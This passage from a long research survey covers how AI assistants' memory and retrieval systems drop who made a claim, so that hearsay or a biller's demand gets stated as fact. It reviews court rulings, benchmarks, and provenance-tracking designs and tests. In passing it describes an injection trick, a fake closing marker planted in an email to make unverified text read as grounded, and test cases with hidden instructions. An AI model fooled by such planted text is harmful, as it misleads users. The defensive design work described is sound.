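The Munich court took a stricter view on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. Google argued that it was only displaying third parties' information, not adopting it as its own. The court disagreed and granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted. It reasoned, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), that the software had rewritten the results in its own words and made connections that none of the linked sources made. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated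 Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting the decision.

Google also argued that users could check the links. The court answered that a chance to disprove a statement through further research doesn't normally remove liability for it. Survey evidence suggests that few users would check anyway. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

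Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case about AI Overviews that mentioned cheap imitations of branded perfumes. It found that Google wasn't using the trademarks as its own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) notes that the Berlin text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them, whereas the Munich text added conclusions and advice. The law firm infers that a provider is more likely to be liable the further an answer moves from its sources. That seems plausible, although trademark use and damaging accusations raise separate legal questions.

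Another question in the United States is whether AI companies are protected by Section 230, which shields online services from liability for information that someone else provides. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the law shouldn't cover software that creates an accusation out of text containing none. This argument is weaker when the software accurately repeats an accusation from its source. American courts may address these questions soon. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a judge refused in July to dismiss a case over false statements by Google's AI, which means only that the case can continue.

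The closest match to Alice's problem is a pair of lawsuits by Sergii Grybniak, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A court found against him on registration but didn't decide the fraud allegations, and he then settled without admitting them. According to the lawsuits, AI systems from Google and X told users that a federal court ruling had established fraud. According to the blog, the words "according to the SEC" in one answer seem true, but "and a federal court ruling" seems incorrect. The answer also attributed the accuser's claim to a court. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it told Alice that her accountant had established the debt.

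None of these decisions settles whether a company is liable when its AI accurately attributes an accusation to the third party who made it. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) notes that suits against people who pass on AI output would fit more naturally into traditional defamation law, though it is unclear what would count as negligence when the false statement came from a language model.

### Whether models keep the distinction

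*Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of whether language models can separate what is true from what someone believes or knows. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Some questions ask whether a person holds a belief they have just stated. If Alice writes "I believe the bill is real. Do I believe the bill is real?", the right answer is yes, whether or not the bill is real. Models often got such questions wrong when the belief was false. Accuracy was 54.4% for first-person beliefs and 80.7% for third-person beliefs. The models also had trouble recognizing that people can only know things that are true. For example, nobody can know that Alice owes $900 if she doesn't.

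*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version, covering 24 models, in November 2025. In *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, Dolan (2025) reports that the newer models were 95% accurate on third-person false beliefs but only 62.6% accurate on first-person ones.

These errors are the opposite of the one in Alice's case. A model that fails the first-person question lets its view of the facts override a report of what someone believes, while the assistant that says "You owe $900" turns a report into a fact. The 95% figure is encouraging for third-party claims, but in KaBLE's questions the belief is explicitly attributed to someone, and that attribution may be missing from a memory store.

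Models have also improved since, so KaBLE's figures for 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to current ones. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* used a different test of who knows and believes what, and gave credit only when a model got every version of a question right. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people and 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is closer to ordinary use. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions, generated by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with 31% of answers having sources that were missing, wrong or didn't support the claim.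 Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

Only 6% of answers had a significant problem separating opinion from fact, and the rate differed little between assistants. In some of these answers, the assistant stated someone else's claim as fact. Copilot said that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", which was a politician's opinion from an interview. It also presented the White House's explanation of its tariff calculations as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

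In other answers, the assistant kept an attribution but credited the wrong party. Copilot cited "an analysis by ZDFheute", a German news service, for a claim about forest fires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's prime minister, when SVT had only reported the criticism. Both answers confuse author and claimant, as when a memory credits Alice with her accountant's opinion. Perplexity found nothing from a Georgian broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The rule from He and Yu against treating missing evidence as a denial would have prevented that answer.

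The 6% figure is less precise than it looks. It ranged from 1% to 17% between broadcasters, and the EBU and BBC acknowledge that some of the variation probably reflects how strictly each team judged. The journalists also rated answers about their own organizations' work. Each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to name broadcasters it hadn't used. An assistant told to name a source for every memory could also name sources it hadn't used, so its designers would need to check each name against the stored record.

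## How retrieval separates grounded from unverified claims

An assistant can check the sources named in its answer against its memory store only if the store has kept those names. One way to keep them is to treat "Alice owes $900" and "a biller claims that Alice owes $900" as different claims as soon as the biller's email arrives. The system stores only the second claim and retrieves it separately from anything Alice has said herself. It then checks that the finished answer still attributes the claim to the biller.

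### The procedure

The pseudocode below has two parts. One runs when a message arrives, and the other runs when the user asks a question.

```
WHEN A MESSAGE ARRIVES
  record the author and the channel (chat, email, log)
  save the original message
  for each claim P in the message:
      X = whoever made the claim
      if X is the user, or the system's own log:
          store P
      else:
          store "X claims that P"
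      attach the author, the channel and a link to the original

WHEN THE USER ASKS A QUESTION
  records    = stored records most relevant to the question
  grounded   = those resting on the user's words or a system log
  unverified = those resting only on what a third party said
  draft      = model(question, grounded, marked block of unverified)
  for each statement in the draft:
      if it states P as fact but the store has only "X claims that P":
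          add the attribution or remove the statement
  release the draft
```

Making the claimant the subject of the record does much to keep unverified claims separate from grounded facts. If a biller says Alice owes $900, the link in a graph starts from the biller instead of joining Alice to $900, so the debt never appears among the facts about Alice. In a plain list, the sentence names the biller. A careless summary could still omit the biller, which is one reason to save the original message as well.

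Retrieval doesn't need to change. "A biller claims that Alice owes $900" still mentions Alice, a debt and an amount, so a similarity search for "What do I owe?" will probably find it. Alice therefore still hears about the email, as she needs to if the bill is real.

Ordinary code can sort the results, because it only has to read fields that the system filled in earlier. A language model identifies who made each claim, and it will probably also draft the answer and split it into statements to check. It can make mistakes at each of these steps.

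The markers around the unverified block also need protection. If the system pasted the biller's email into the block word for word, the biller could include a fake closing marker, and the model might read the rest of the email as grounded. The code that builds the block should first remove any fake markers from the email.

### Alice's five records

Suppose Alice asks for help planning the family dinner and paying her bills, so that all five of her records are relevant. The system would have stored them like this:

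| | Author and channel | Stored as | Returned as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, chat | Alice is vegetarian | Grounded |
| 2 | Alice's sister, email | Alice's sister claims that dinner has moved to Saturday | Unverified |
| 3 | Unknown biller, email | An unknown biller claims that Alice owes $900 | Unverified |
| 4 | Alice, chat | Alice's accountant claims that the $900 bill is real | Unverified |
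| 5 | The assistant, weekly summary | A repeat of record 3, linked to it | Unverified, merged with record 3 |

Record 4 comes from Alice, but its content goes in the unverified part because it depends on what the accountant said. The record also notes that Alice reported the conversation, so the assistant can safely tell her, "You told me your accountant thinks the bill is real." Record 5 needs its link to the email because without it, the system would have only a statement by the assistant about Alice, with nothing to show that it came from the biller.

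The model would then see this text:

> GROUNDED
>
> Alice is vegetarian. (Alice, in chat)
>
> START OF UNVERIFIED CLAIMS. Do not state these as fact. If you use one, name the person who made it.
>
> Alice's sister claims that dinner has moved to Saturday. (Email from her usual address)
>
> An unknown biller claims that Alice owes $900. (Email, repeated in the assistant's weekly summary)
>
> Alice's accountant claims that the $900 bill is real. (Reported by Alice in chat. The accountant had seen the biller's email.)
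>
> END OF UNVERIFIED CLAIMS

The model now has the information it needs, but it may still write a bad answer. Suppose its draft reads "Dinner is on Saturday, so book somewhere with vegetarian dishes, and pay your $900 bill first." The check should find that only the sister's email supports the day of the dinner, and change the sentence to "Your sister wrote that dinner has moved to Saturday."

The claim that Alice owes $900 is harder to catch because the draft only assumes it, in the phrase "pay your $900 bill". Checking only direct statements would miss it, so the check also has to identify the assumptions in each sentence.

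The check also has to compare names. "Your accountant emailed you asking for $900" combines details from two real records and attributes the request to the wrong person. A check that pooled all the retrieved text might pass this sentence, because each part has some support there.

### Veracium

Veracium is an open-source Python library that follows much of this procedure. Spencer released it after testing several memory designs, and based it on the one that did best. Socket's *veracium*, a page from a software-security company, reproduces the library's README, or introductory documentation. In the README's example, which is nearly the same as Alice's case, a user named "alice" is vegetarian, and an email from "billing@scam" tells her she owes $900.

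A developer saves a message by calling `remember` with the user's name and the text. An `author` argument records who wrote the text, and its value is `THIRD_PARTY` for the email in the example. The developer's own software supplies `author`, which is "the trust-critical input" according to the README.

Veracium stores a third party's statement as a link of the type `third_party_claim`, with the claimant as its subject. The biller's demand is therefore stored as the biller's claim, never as a fact about Alice. The library also keeps dated records of events, called episodes. A language model compiles a short overview of the user from the links and episodes. The overview is a cached copy, so a mistake in it doesn't replace the underlying records.

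A separate rule holds back claims about debts, payments and renewals because of their content, however plausible they look. This helps when trust in a sender is exploited: a designer might reasonably trust Alice's sister about family plans, but a fraudster who forged her address would benefit from that trust. Under the content rule, a demand for a wire transfer in the sister's name stays in quarantine while her news about dinner gets through. Spencer reports this result for a similar pair of messages. The rule is crude, since it treats a genuine clinic's bill the same way as a fake one. It also doesn't catch a forged email that moves the dinner to Friday.

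When the assistant retrieves memories, an assertion gate determines which ones it may state as fact. According to Spencer, the assistant may never assert facts supported only by third-party evidence, which appear, if at all, as "explicitly fenced unverified claims". The gate gives a record drawn from several sources no more trust than the weakest of them. This rule would stop the assistant's weekly summary from turning the biller's claim into a fact, a problem that Veracium's first production user ran into with a real mailbox.

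The gate also has to cover episodes. In Spencer's tests of the earlier design, a false demand came back through an episode recording that the user had received an auto-renewal notice at $890. The notice had arrived, so the record was accurate, but it included the amount demanded. For Alice, an entry such as "received a bill for her $900 debt" would cause the same problem, even though an email did arrive.

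The `recall` function retrieves memories and returns grounded and unverified claims in a single text, where a flag marks the unverified ones. In the README's example, the developer calls it with the request "suggest a lunch spot" and takes the text from the `context` field. According to a comment in the code, this text states the vegetarian constraint and also includes the $900 claim, "rendered under a never-assert flag", even though the request was about lunch.

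The developer then puts this text into a prompt for the model they have chosen. The model could still write "You owe $900" despite the flag, and `recall` can't catch this because it runs before the draft is written. Developers who use `recall` with their own model have to add their own check if they want the draft checked.

### Observed, derived and unverified roles

He and Yu describe a fuller design that controls what enters the store, what the model may see and what the assistant may release. When the system admits an item to the store, it assigns the item one of nine roles, which form three groups. The examples from Alice's case don't come from the paper.

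| Group | Roles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event, attributed report | A log entry showing that an email arrived. "The biller wrote that Alice owes $900" |
| Derived | Deterministic derivation, memory interpretation, recorded belief | A total that code added up from stored invoices. The assistant's weekly summary |
| Unverified | Model prior, unverified retrieval, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis | A guess that Alice loves tofu. A passage from a web page with no confirmed author |

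In this table, "grounded" applies to the report that the biller made the claim, not to the debt itself. If the system can't authenticate the email, even the report is no longer grounded. Veracium instead marks the debt itself as unverified, no matter who sent the email. Both designs stop the assistant from telling Alice that she owes $900.

The system can't give a new item a grounded role if that item draws directly on an unverified one. It also never overwrites an item to change its role. It creates a new item and links it to everything it used, so a guess can lead to a hypothesis but stays in the store as a guess. Similarly, a summary of the biller's email would become an interpretation, with a link back to the report.

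### Generating, verifying and revising an answer

In He and Yu's design, the model writes a draft, and separate software checks it before the user sees it. The software picks out each statement about the user, the assistant or people they know, and skips general knowledge, such as how to cook lentils. It then turns each statement into a structured query that covers the subject, the claim about the subject, the period the claim applies to, and whether the draft presents the claim as a fact or a report.

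The software then looks for evidence and assigns each query one of three statuses: supported, unknown or unavailable. "Unavailable" means the system needs a record it can no longer read, perhaps because someone erased it. The software can also flag evidence that conflicts, has expired or is off limits to the person asking. It would mark "Alice owes $900" as unknown and "the biller wrote that Alice owes $900" as supported.

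The assistant may release a statement about its user only if all of these conditions hold:

- the statement exactly matches a claim in the supporting evidence;
- that evidence meets the standard in the system's policy;
- the wording includes any qualification the policy requires, such as an attribution or a date;
- the person asking may hear it;
- the store hasn't changed since the model read it, or the policy allows an answer that makes clear it describes the earlier state.

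The exact match keeps the two versions of the debt separate, so the biller's report can't support a statement of the debt as fact. The condition about changes to the store covers new information that arrives during drafting. For example, Alice might write from her phone that the clinic has cancelled the bill while the assistant is preparing an answer on her laptop.

If a statement fails, the software can send the model a description of the error and have it generate a new draft, which goes through the whole check again. It can also replace the statement with a fixed reply, such as one saying that the assistant has no recorded evidence of the debt.

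He and Yu prove that every answer released this way meets the conditions, but the proof assumes that each part of the system works correctly, including that the software finds every relevant statement in the draft and interprets it properly. They acknowledge that this is difficult in ordinary language, and that hidden assumptions, like the one in "pay your $900 bill", are a weak point. The guarantee also applies only to output that passes through the check. If an assistant could pay bills through a separate tool, it might send the $900 without ever stating that Alice owed it.

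### What the 24 test cases show

He and Yu wrote 24 test cases by hand for a simplified version of the software. In 19 of them, the system was about to make a statement that it should block or qualify. In the other five, the statement had proper support and should pass. The 19 unsafe cases covered a range of problems:

| Why the statement was unsafe | Cases |
|---|---|
| It came from a model's guess, an instruction hidden in a document, a simulation or an invented summary | 4 |
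| Its supporting records overlapped in their sources, so there was too little independent evidence | 3 |
| The evidence was private, meant for another purpose, or erased | 3 |
| The evidence had expired or wasn't in force yet | 3 |
| Current records contradicted each other | 2 |
| A newer version had replaced it | 2 |
| The system had revoked its source | 1 |
| The store had changed before release | 1 |

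The full set of rules blocked 17 of the 19 unsafe statements. For the other two, which were contradictions, it gave a reply that disclosed the conflict. It also passed all five supported statements. A rule that treated anything retrieved or generated as fact released all 19 unsafe statements, and a rule that used source tags released 18.

These results show that the code applies He and Yu's rules as intended. The test used no language model and supplied each claim in structured form, so it didn't cover extracting claims from ordinary sentences. The simplified software also omits the checks on a message's origin and the full search through linked records. The results therefore can't show how often a real assistant would state an unverified claim.

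The comparison with source tags is weaker evidence than 18 out of 19 might suggest. Many of the cases depend on dates, permissions or corrections, which a source tag can't capture. Only the seven cases in the first two rows of the table are mainly about where a claim came from. Even there, the tag rule must have been fairly lenient. It blocked only one statement in total, so it must have released at least three of the four in the first row, although the test data gave these sources names like "untrusted_web_page". A rule that blocked every statement from a source with such a tag would presumably have done better.

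The second row shows a limitation of tags. When a case needed corroboration, the policy required two independent sources, but the records' tags don't show whether two records go back to the same email. Alice's store has this problem, since the biller's email and the weekly summary would carry different tags.

He and Yu also say their design would fail if the software missed too many statements, if it blocked too many valid answers, or if a simpler rule proved just as safe and useful with less delay. Checking this would require a test with real models and real conversations, and they have published a plan for one.

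### Ranking sources by reliability

A simpler approach is to keep one list of results and move doubtful sources down it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a number for its type of source:

score = similarity × reliability

They set the reliability of peer-reviewed research at 0.95, government sources at 0.90, blogs at 0.50, unknown sources at 0.35 and AI-generated text at 0.30. These values are their own judgments about health information. The system finds 15 documents by similarity, then reranks them and keeps the best five.

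They tested this with ten questions and 120 health documents, including ten misleading ones they had written to closely match the questions. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two questions. With so few questions, these figures are only a rough guide.

Ranking would help Alice even less, because it only orders her records against each other, and she has no reliable record about debts to put above the biller's email. Suppose she asks what she owes, and the biller's email has a similarity of 0.9. An unknown source has a reliability of 0.35, so the email scores 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315. Her sister's email might have a reliability of 0.75, but it is about dinner, so its similarity could be 0.2 and its score 0.15, which ranks it below the biller's.

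The model also receives the email's text without its score. Unless the system adds a label, "Alice owes $900" looks the same whether it ranked first or fifth. Discarding everything below a certain score would hide some true and useful messages sent by strangers, such as a new dentist moving an appointment.

Ranking by reliability can still be useful alongside separation, for choosing which unverified claims to include when they don't all fit in the prompt.

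### Linking records to their original sources

Other systems focus on linking each record to its source text. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory that saves the user's messages unchanged before a language model extracts facts from them. The software then checks each proposed fact against the original message. The wording must overlap enough, and any dates, amounts or website names must match. The subject must appear in the source or among the people and things already recorded in the system, and the fact must preserve any negation or doubt. In one audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly for overlapping too little with the source or containing invented values.

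This would catch a summary that changed $900 to $9,000, and could also catch one that turned "I might owe $900" into "Alice owes $900". But the biller's email contains no such hedge, so if Alice pasted it into the chat, "Alice owes $900" could pass every check. Joshi acknowledges this limit, writing that "Provenance establishes source support, not external truth."

Eywa also returns two fields when the assistant looks something up, but one contains the retrieved memories and the other contains instructions for answering. A developer can choose strict instructions, which allow only direct evidence, or looser ones that allow some inference. The biller's email could count as direct evidence, so even the strict setting might not keep the assistant from repeating its claim.

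In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) add a rule that the assistant may cite only records it has opened, and must decline to answer unless each claim in its answer is supported by one of them. They argue that this rules out fabrication. The rule would make it much harder for the assistant to invent a debt, but the assistant could still state "You owe $900" as fact and cite the biller's email. One part of the system's memory holds only facts from notes the user has curated, which is close to a store of grounded claims. However, the system searches this part alongside two others and merges the results into one answer with a single confidence score, so the user would have to check the citations to see which claims came from their own notes.

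Links make it easier to recover a missing claimant. TierMem, the system by Zhu and colleagues, keeps summaries and an original log. It uses a small model trained to open the log when the summary lacks an exact value, a negation or an attribution that the answer needs. Compared with searching the whole log, using the links to choose which pages to open raised overall accuracy from 83.6% to 85.1%. On the questions where the system opened the log, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.7%.

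The system still has to detect when it needs the original. TierMem's small model identified about 72% of the questions that the summaries couldn't answer but the log could. "Alice owes $900" is especially hard to catch because it looks like a complete answer to "What do I owe?" and nothing in it suggests that a claimant is missing. If the record names the claimant, the system doesn't have to detect the omission, and Alice or the assistant can follow the link to read exactly what the biller wrote.

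### When the recorded author is wrong

Every later step depends on who the system recorded as the author and the claimant. If it saves the biller's email as Alice's own message, it will store "Alice owes $900" as a plain fact and return it as grounded. The check on the draft will approve "You owe $900" because it compares the draft with the same faulty record. The assistant may also add "as you told me", which makes the error more convincing.

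This could easily happen through a programming mistake. In the example that Socket reproduces, the call that saves Alice's own statement leaves out the `author` argument, and Veracium treats the statement as hers. A developer who forgot the argument when saving emails might therefore record them all as the user's words. The rule about debts and payments might not help, because the README describes it as part of how third-party claims are handled.

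Recording a user's own statement as a third party's does less damage than the reverse. If the system made this mistake with Alice's statement that she is vegetarian, the assistant would say "Someone told me you're vegetarian", which is strange but easy for her to correct. So when a system can't tell who wrote a message, treating it as a third party's is safer.

A forged email in the sister's name is less harmful than one recorded as Alice's. The assistant would say "Your sister wrote that dinner has moved to Friday", which is false, but Alice can check with her sister. If she learns that her sister didn't write it, the system in He and Yu's design can revoke the email, and every claim that depended on it loses its support unless other valid evidence remains. The links between records make this possible, but someone has to notice the forgery first.

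## How reported remarks turn into plain facts when memory is written

A store can lose a claim's source even if the developer's code has no bugs, because the language model that consolidates messages may keep the claim but omit who made it or how sure they were. This laundering can happen without anyone intending it.

### Why names and doubts are easy to cut

Developers mostly judge memory systems by how accurate the resulting answers are, how fast the systems run and how much text they use. Chhikara and colleagues compared Mem0 with its rivals by scoring answers to the LoCoMo questions. Mem0 reports that a later version raised its LoCoMo score from 71.4 to 91.6 and extracts memories in about half the time. But on a question that is only about when dinner is, a record that omits "my sister says" scores as well as one that includes it, and it is shorter. Kwon (2026) points out in *FACTWASH*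 that a summary can do well on accuracy, speed and length while dropping who said something and how sure they were.

The model's instructions can add to the problem. Graphiti is a program that builds memory graphs. A version of its extraction prompt on Glama, a site that hosts copies of open-source code, tells the model to paraphrase the source instead of quoting it, and to work out the date when a message says "last week". Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, adapted a Graphiti prompt that also forbids adding "confidence commentary" to a fact. The ban was probably meant to stop the model from adding its own remarks, but a model could easily apply it to the speaker's doubts and remove them.

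### From "someone said" to a dated fact

Kwon's experiments also feature an Alice, but this one is an employee whose access to company systems depends on her role. In the example that opens *FACTWASH*, an assistant hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026." Comparing the two sentences shows four changes:

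1. The promotion stays, but "someone said" disappears.
2. "This morning" becomes a calendar date.
3. "Promoted" becomes the more specific "elevated to administrator status".
4. The result is a complete sentence, with no sign that anything is missing.

The system should replace "this morning" with the actual date, because the phrase would mislead anyone who read it a week later. But the date also makes a rumour look like an official record.

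Sometimes the software adds a date that the source never gave. When Kwon gave Mem0 the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg", Mem0 stored that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". In another record from the same test, "reportedly" became "user reports". That record still attributes the claim, but to the user, who was only passing on what others had said.

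### What memory products stored

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tested two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem. Kwon gave each one a false claim that Alice had become an administrator, worded in five ways, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Both products stored all five versions as plain facts. A third store, which kept every message word for word, turned none of them into plain facts.

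These results are weaker than they look. Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but none of the five contains a word like "probably" or "reportedly", so the products had no explicit doubt to remove. The test counted a record as laundered if it stated the claim without an attribution word such as "said" or "noted". The word-for-word store put "user:" before each message, which counted as attribution, so it was bound to score zero. The test does show that both products dropped the fact that the claim came from a user.

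Kwon then tried four language models as Mem0's extractor. Each stored at least four of the five claims without expressing uncertainty, which is unsurprising because the originals expressed none. The models differed more in whether they kept the source. GPT-4o mini kept an attribution in three of the five records and Qwen 2.5 in one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 kept none.

A smaller test of Zep, a hosted service that stores memories as a graph, did include explicit hedges. Kwon gave it claims about twelve people. When a message said someone was "probably an admin", Zep never stored this as a plain fact. But it stored 11 of 12 rumours as plain facts, and it removed the source from all 12 claims that had one. Zep keeps the original message, so a developer could still recover the source. But an assistant might retrieve only the plain claim from the graph.

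Kwon also found that the doubt was still present after software converted a sentence into an embedding. A simple classifier could tell hedged claims from confident ones by their embeddings every time. The doubt was lost when the language model rewrote the text. But the difference between hedged and confident claims has little effect on similarity search. On a scale where 1 means identical, "Rumor has it that Alice is an admin" scored 0.87 against the confident version, and a confident paraphrase scored 0.90.

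### Claims the user never endorsed

Zhan and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from somewhere else and the user never endorsed it. For example, the user might say their home city is Asterhaven in one conversation, while in the other a search result might include a third-party report saying so. Seven language models wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from memory products. Another model judged the memories.

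| What happened to claims the user hadn't endorsed | Share |
|---|---|
| Left out of memory | 74.0% |
| Stored as plain facts or instructions | 17.8% |
| Stored with their source or doubt intact | 8.2% |

When the user had stated the claim, the models stored it 61.5% of the time. So the source affected which claims they kept, but they usually left the source out of the record. Omitting a claim is safer than storing it as plain fact, but it also loses useful messages like the one about Saturday's dinner.

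The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Under one set that Zhan and colleagues wrote themselves, which told the model not to add provenance, about 96% of the unendorsed claims that reached memory were stored without their source or any sign of doubt. Under the instructions adapted from LangMem, which tell the model to qualify reported or uncertain information, the share was about 47%.

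When Zhan and colleagues also marked the claim in the text and required the models to store it, the models turned 55.8% of all unendorsed claims into plain facts. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty cut this to 9.9%, with almost no change in how many claims the models stored. The rate fell from 56.3% to 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 54.6% to 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the underlying model is the main weakness. That fits the GPT-5.4 mini result, but the instruction nearly solved the problem for Gemini. A real system may do worse because it has no experimenter to mark the important claim.

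A separate step can label the source after the memory has been written. In the same study, Qwen3.7-Max read each of 4,453 records alongside the original conversation and picked the message that best supported the record. Ordinary code then assigned a label according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. The labels matched the reference labels 98.7% of the time. This method works only while the system still has the conversation, and it identifies only who wrote the message, even when the message reports someone else's claim.

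### Corrections the store never receives

Recording a remark as plain fact can cause harm even when the remark was true. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon wrote conversations that mentioned Alice's promotion and then moved on to other subjects. Alice later lost the role. Mem0 and LangMem both updated their records when the same conversation included this correction, but both kept the promotion in all four conversations when the change came up only in a session that the store did not receive. One of Mem0's records read "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026 and is now handling deploys".

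A memory system can't store a correction it hasn't received, but it can show how old its information is. Mem0's record at least gives the date of the promotion, although "is now" sounds current whenever someone reads it. LangMem stored that Alice "was promoted to admin last week", which becomes misleading within days. The assistant in Kwon's test then gave Alice access based on these records. Similarly, if the biller phoned the other Alice to apologize for a mistake, her assistant would still have only the email asking for $900.

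A late correction may not replace the old record either. The version of Mem0 that Chhikara and colleagues described could update or delete memories, but the current version only adds them. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, Mem0 keeps both facts and relies on retrieval to rank the current fact higher. This preserves the history and prevents a false message from erasing a true record, but the assistant could still give an outdated answer if retrieval returned only the older fact.

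### Checking a record against its source

Kwon released a program, also called FACTWASH, to catch laundering before a record enters the store. It finds the sentence in the source that shares the most content words with the new record, then looks for seven kinds of damage. If it can't find a matching sentence, it marks the record as uncheckable instead of passing it.

Most of the checks rely on lists of words, such as "not", "might" and "according to". To see how complete the lists were, Kwon ran four of them on sentences from a collection of 105,596 that other researchers had already annotated.

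| Check | Problem it looks for | Share of the relevant wording found |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The source denied something that the record states | 94% |
| Condition | The record drops an "if" | 67% |
| Hedge | The record drops the speaker's doubt | 66% |
| Attribution | The record drops who said it | 49% |
| Time | The source dated the claim but the record doesn't | Not tested |
| Missing basis | The record keeps a conclusion but not the figures behind it | No word list |
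| Broken total | The total no longer follows from the figures | No word list |

English has only a few common ways to say "not", so Kwon could list nearly all of them. Adding three terms raised the share of negations found from 88% to 94%, and no other candidate met the rule for inclusion. The list covers only explicit negation, so it can miss a phrase such as "failed to pay".

People have far more ways to say they heard something from someone else. The same process only raised the share of attributions found from 42% to 49%, and the program still missed words such as "overheard" and "scuttlebutt". In another test, Kwon added forty terms to catch a set of unusual hedges and attributions. The program then found 92% of that set but only 14% of a similar new set. Kwon expected conditions to behave like negation, but the list found only two thirds of them, so they fit this explanation less well.

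A small language model, asked whether a single sentence attributed a claim to someone, found 60% of the attributions in a sample, compared with 45% for the word list. But models did poorly when they had to judge a whole record. Of 20 stored records that Kwon considered misleading, FACTWASH flagged 95%, while two Claude models, asked whether each record would mislead a reader, flagged 30% and 50%. The models often approved a record because its "core fact" had survived, which is a poor test for laundering because laundering by definition leaves the claim in place. On a set of deliberately unusual phrasings, however, the smaller Claude model did better than FACTWASH, with 92% to 58%.

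Kwon also ran FACTWASH on Mem0's output for ten remarks that contained explicit hearsay. Mem0 stored nothing for two of them, and FACTWASH flagged five of the other eight records. This is a fairer test of hedged remarks than the five sentences in *Manufactured Confidence*, but it was a single run, and some of the flags could be false alarms.

### Hearsay and business email

Kwon reports that 55% of bad records from conversational hearsay had lost a hedge, source or similar qualification, compared with 7% of bad records from business email. *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon's follow-up paper, mistakenly describes these figures as shares of all stored records.

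The counts behind them are small:

| Source | Bad records | Lost a qualification | Wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational hearsay | 20 | 11 (55%) | 9 |
| Business email | 29 | 2 (7%) | 27 |

The emails came from Enron, an energy company whose internal correspondence became public. The 27 other errors in the email records were false, invented or inferred claims, so the model had mostly added something rather than dropped something. For example, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the stored memory was "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". FACTWASH's seven checks can't catch this error because the email contained no doubt or attribution for the model to remove. An optional check for added claims found 8 of the 27.

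The difference between the two sources is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Kwon wrote the hearsay conversations to contain hearsay, so 55% is likely higher than the rate in ordinary conversation. Kwon was also the only person to label the records, and a second blind pass over 40 of the email records matched the first on only 70%.

We can infer little from the 7% figure about an inbox like Alice's. Colleagues at Enron mostly exchanged uncontested information about work, so dropping a source rarely misled anyone. A false bill recorded without its source could mislead, and FACTWASH, like Eywa's checks, could miss the problem because the biller's email contains no hedge or attribution for a record to drop.

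### Writing the source in a labelled field

It may be possible to prevent some of this loss by changing how the system writes down a claim in the first place. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon compared two ways of recording a source and a doubt. For Alice's debt they would look like this:

> Alice owes $900
> SOURCE: an email from an unknown biller
> CERTAINTY: unverified

> Alice owes $900 (per an email from an unknown biller; unverified)

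Kwon wrote 60 claims in both forms, on subjects from medicine to scheduling. Kwon put each claim in a note alongside seven routine filler notes and had a model compress all eight into 25 words or, in a harder version, 12. A second copy of the model, which didn't know which form the note had used, judged whether the result stated the claim as fact, kept its doubt or source, or left it out.

| Model | Labelled field | Aside in brackets |
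|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |

The figures measure how often the doubt or source survived. The labelled field did better for 37 claims and worse for 2 on Haiku, and better for 30 and worse for 8 on Sonnet. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The labelled field's advantage was 15.6 percentage points, almost the same as before.

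Labelled claims did better than asides but still often failed, though many of the failures were harmless omissions. With a 25-word limit, Haiku dropped 45% of the labelled claims and stored 11% as plain facts. It dropped 52% of the asides and stored 28% as plain facts. The two forms performed much more alike with higher word limits, so the format matters most when space is short.

Kwon also varied the parts of the format separately to find out why it worked. The table gives the change in percentage points. The rows don't add up to the total effect because they compare different pairs of formats.

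| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels | +9.7 | +12.8 |
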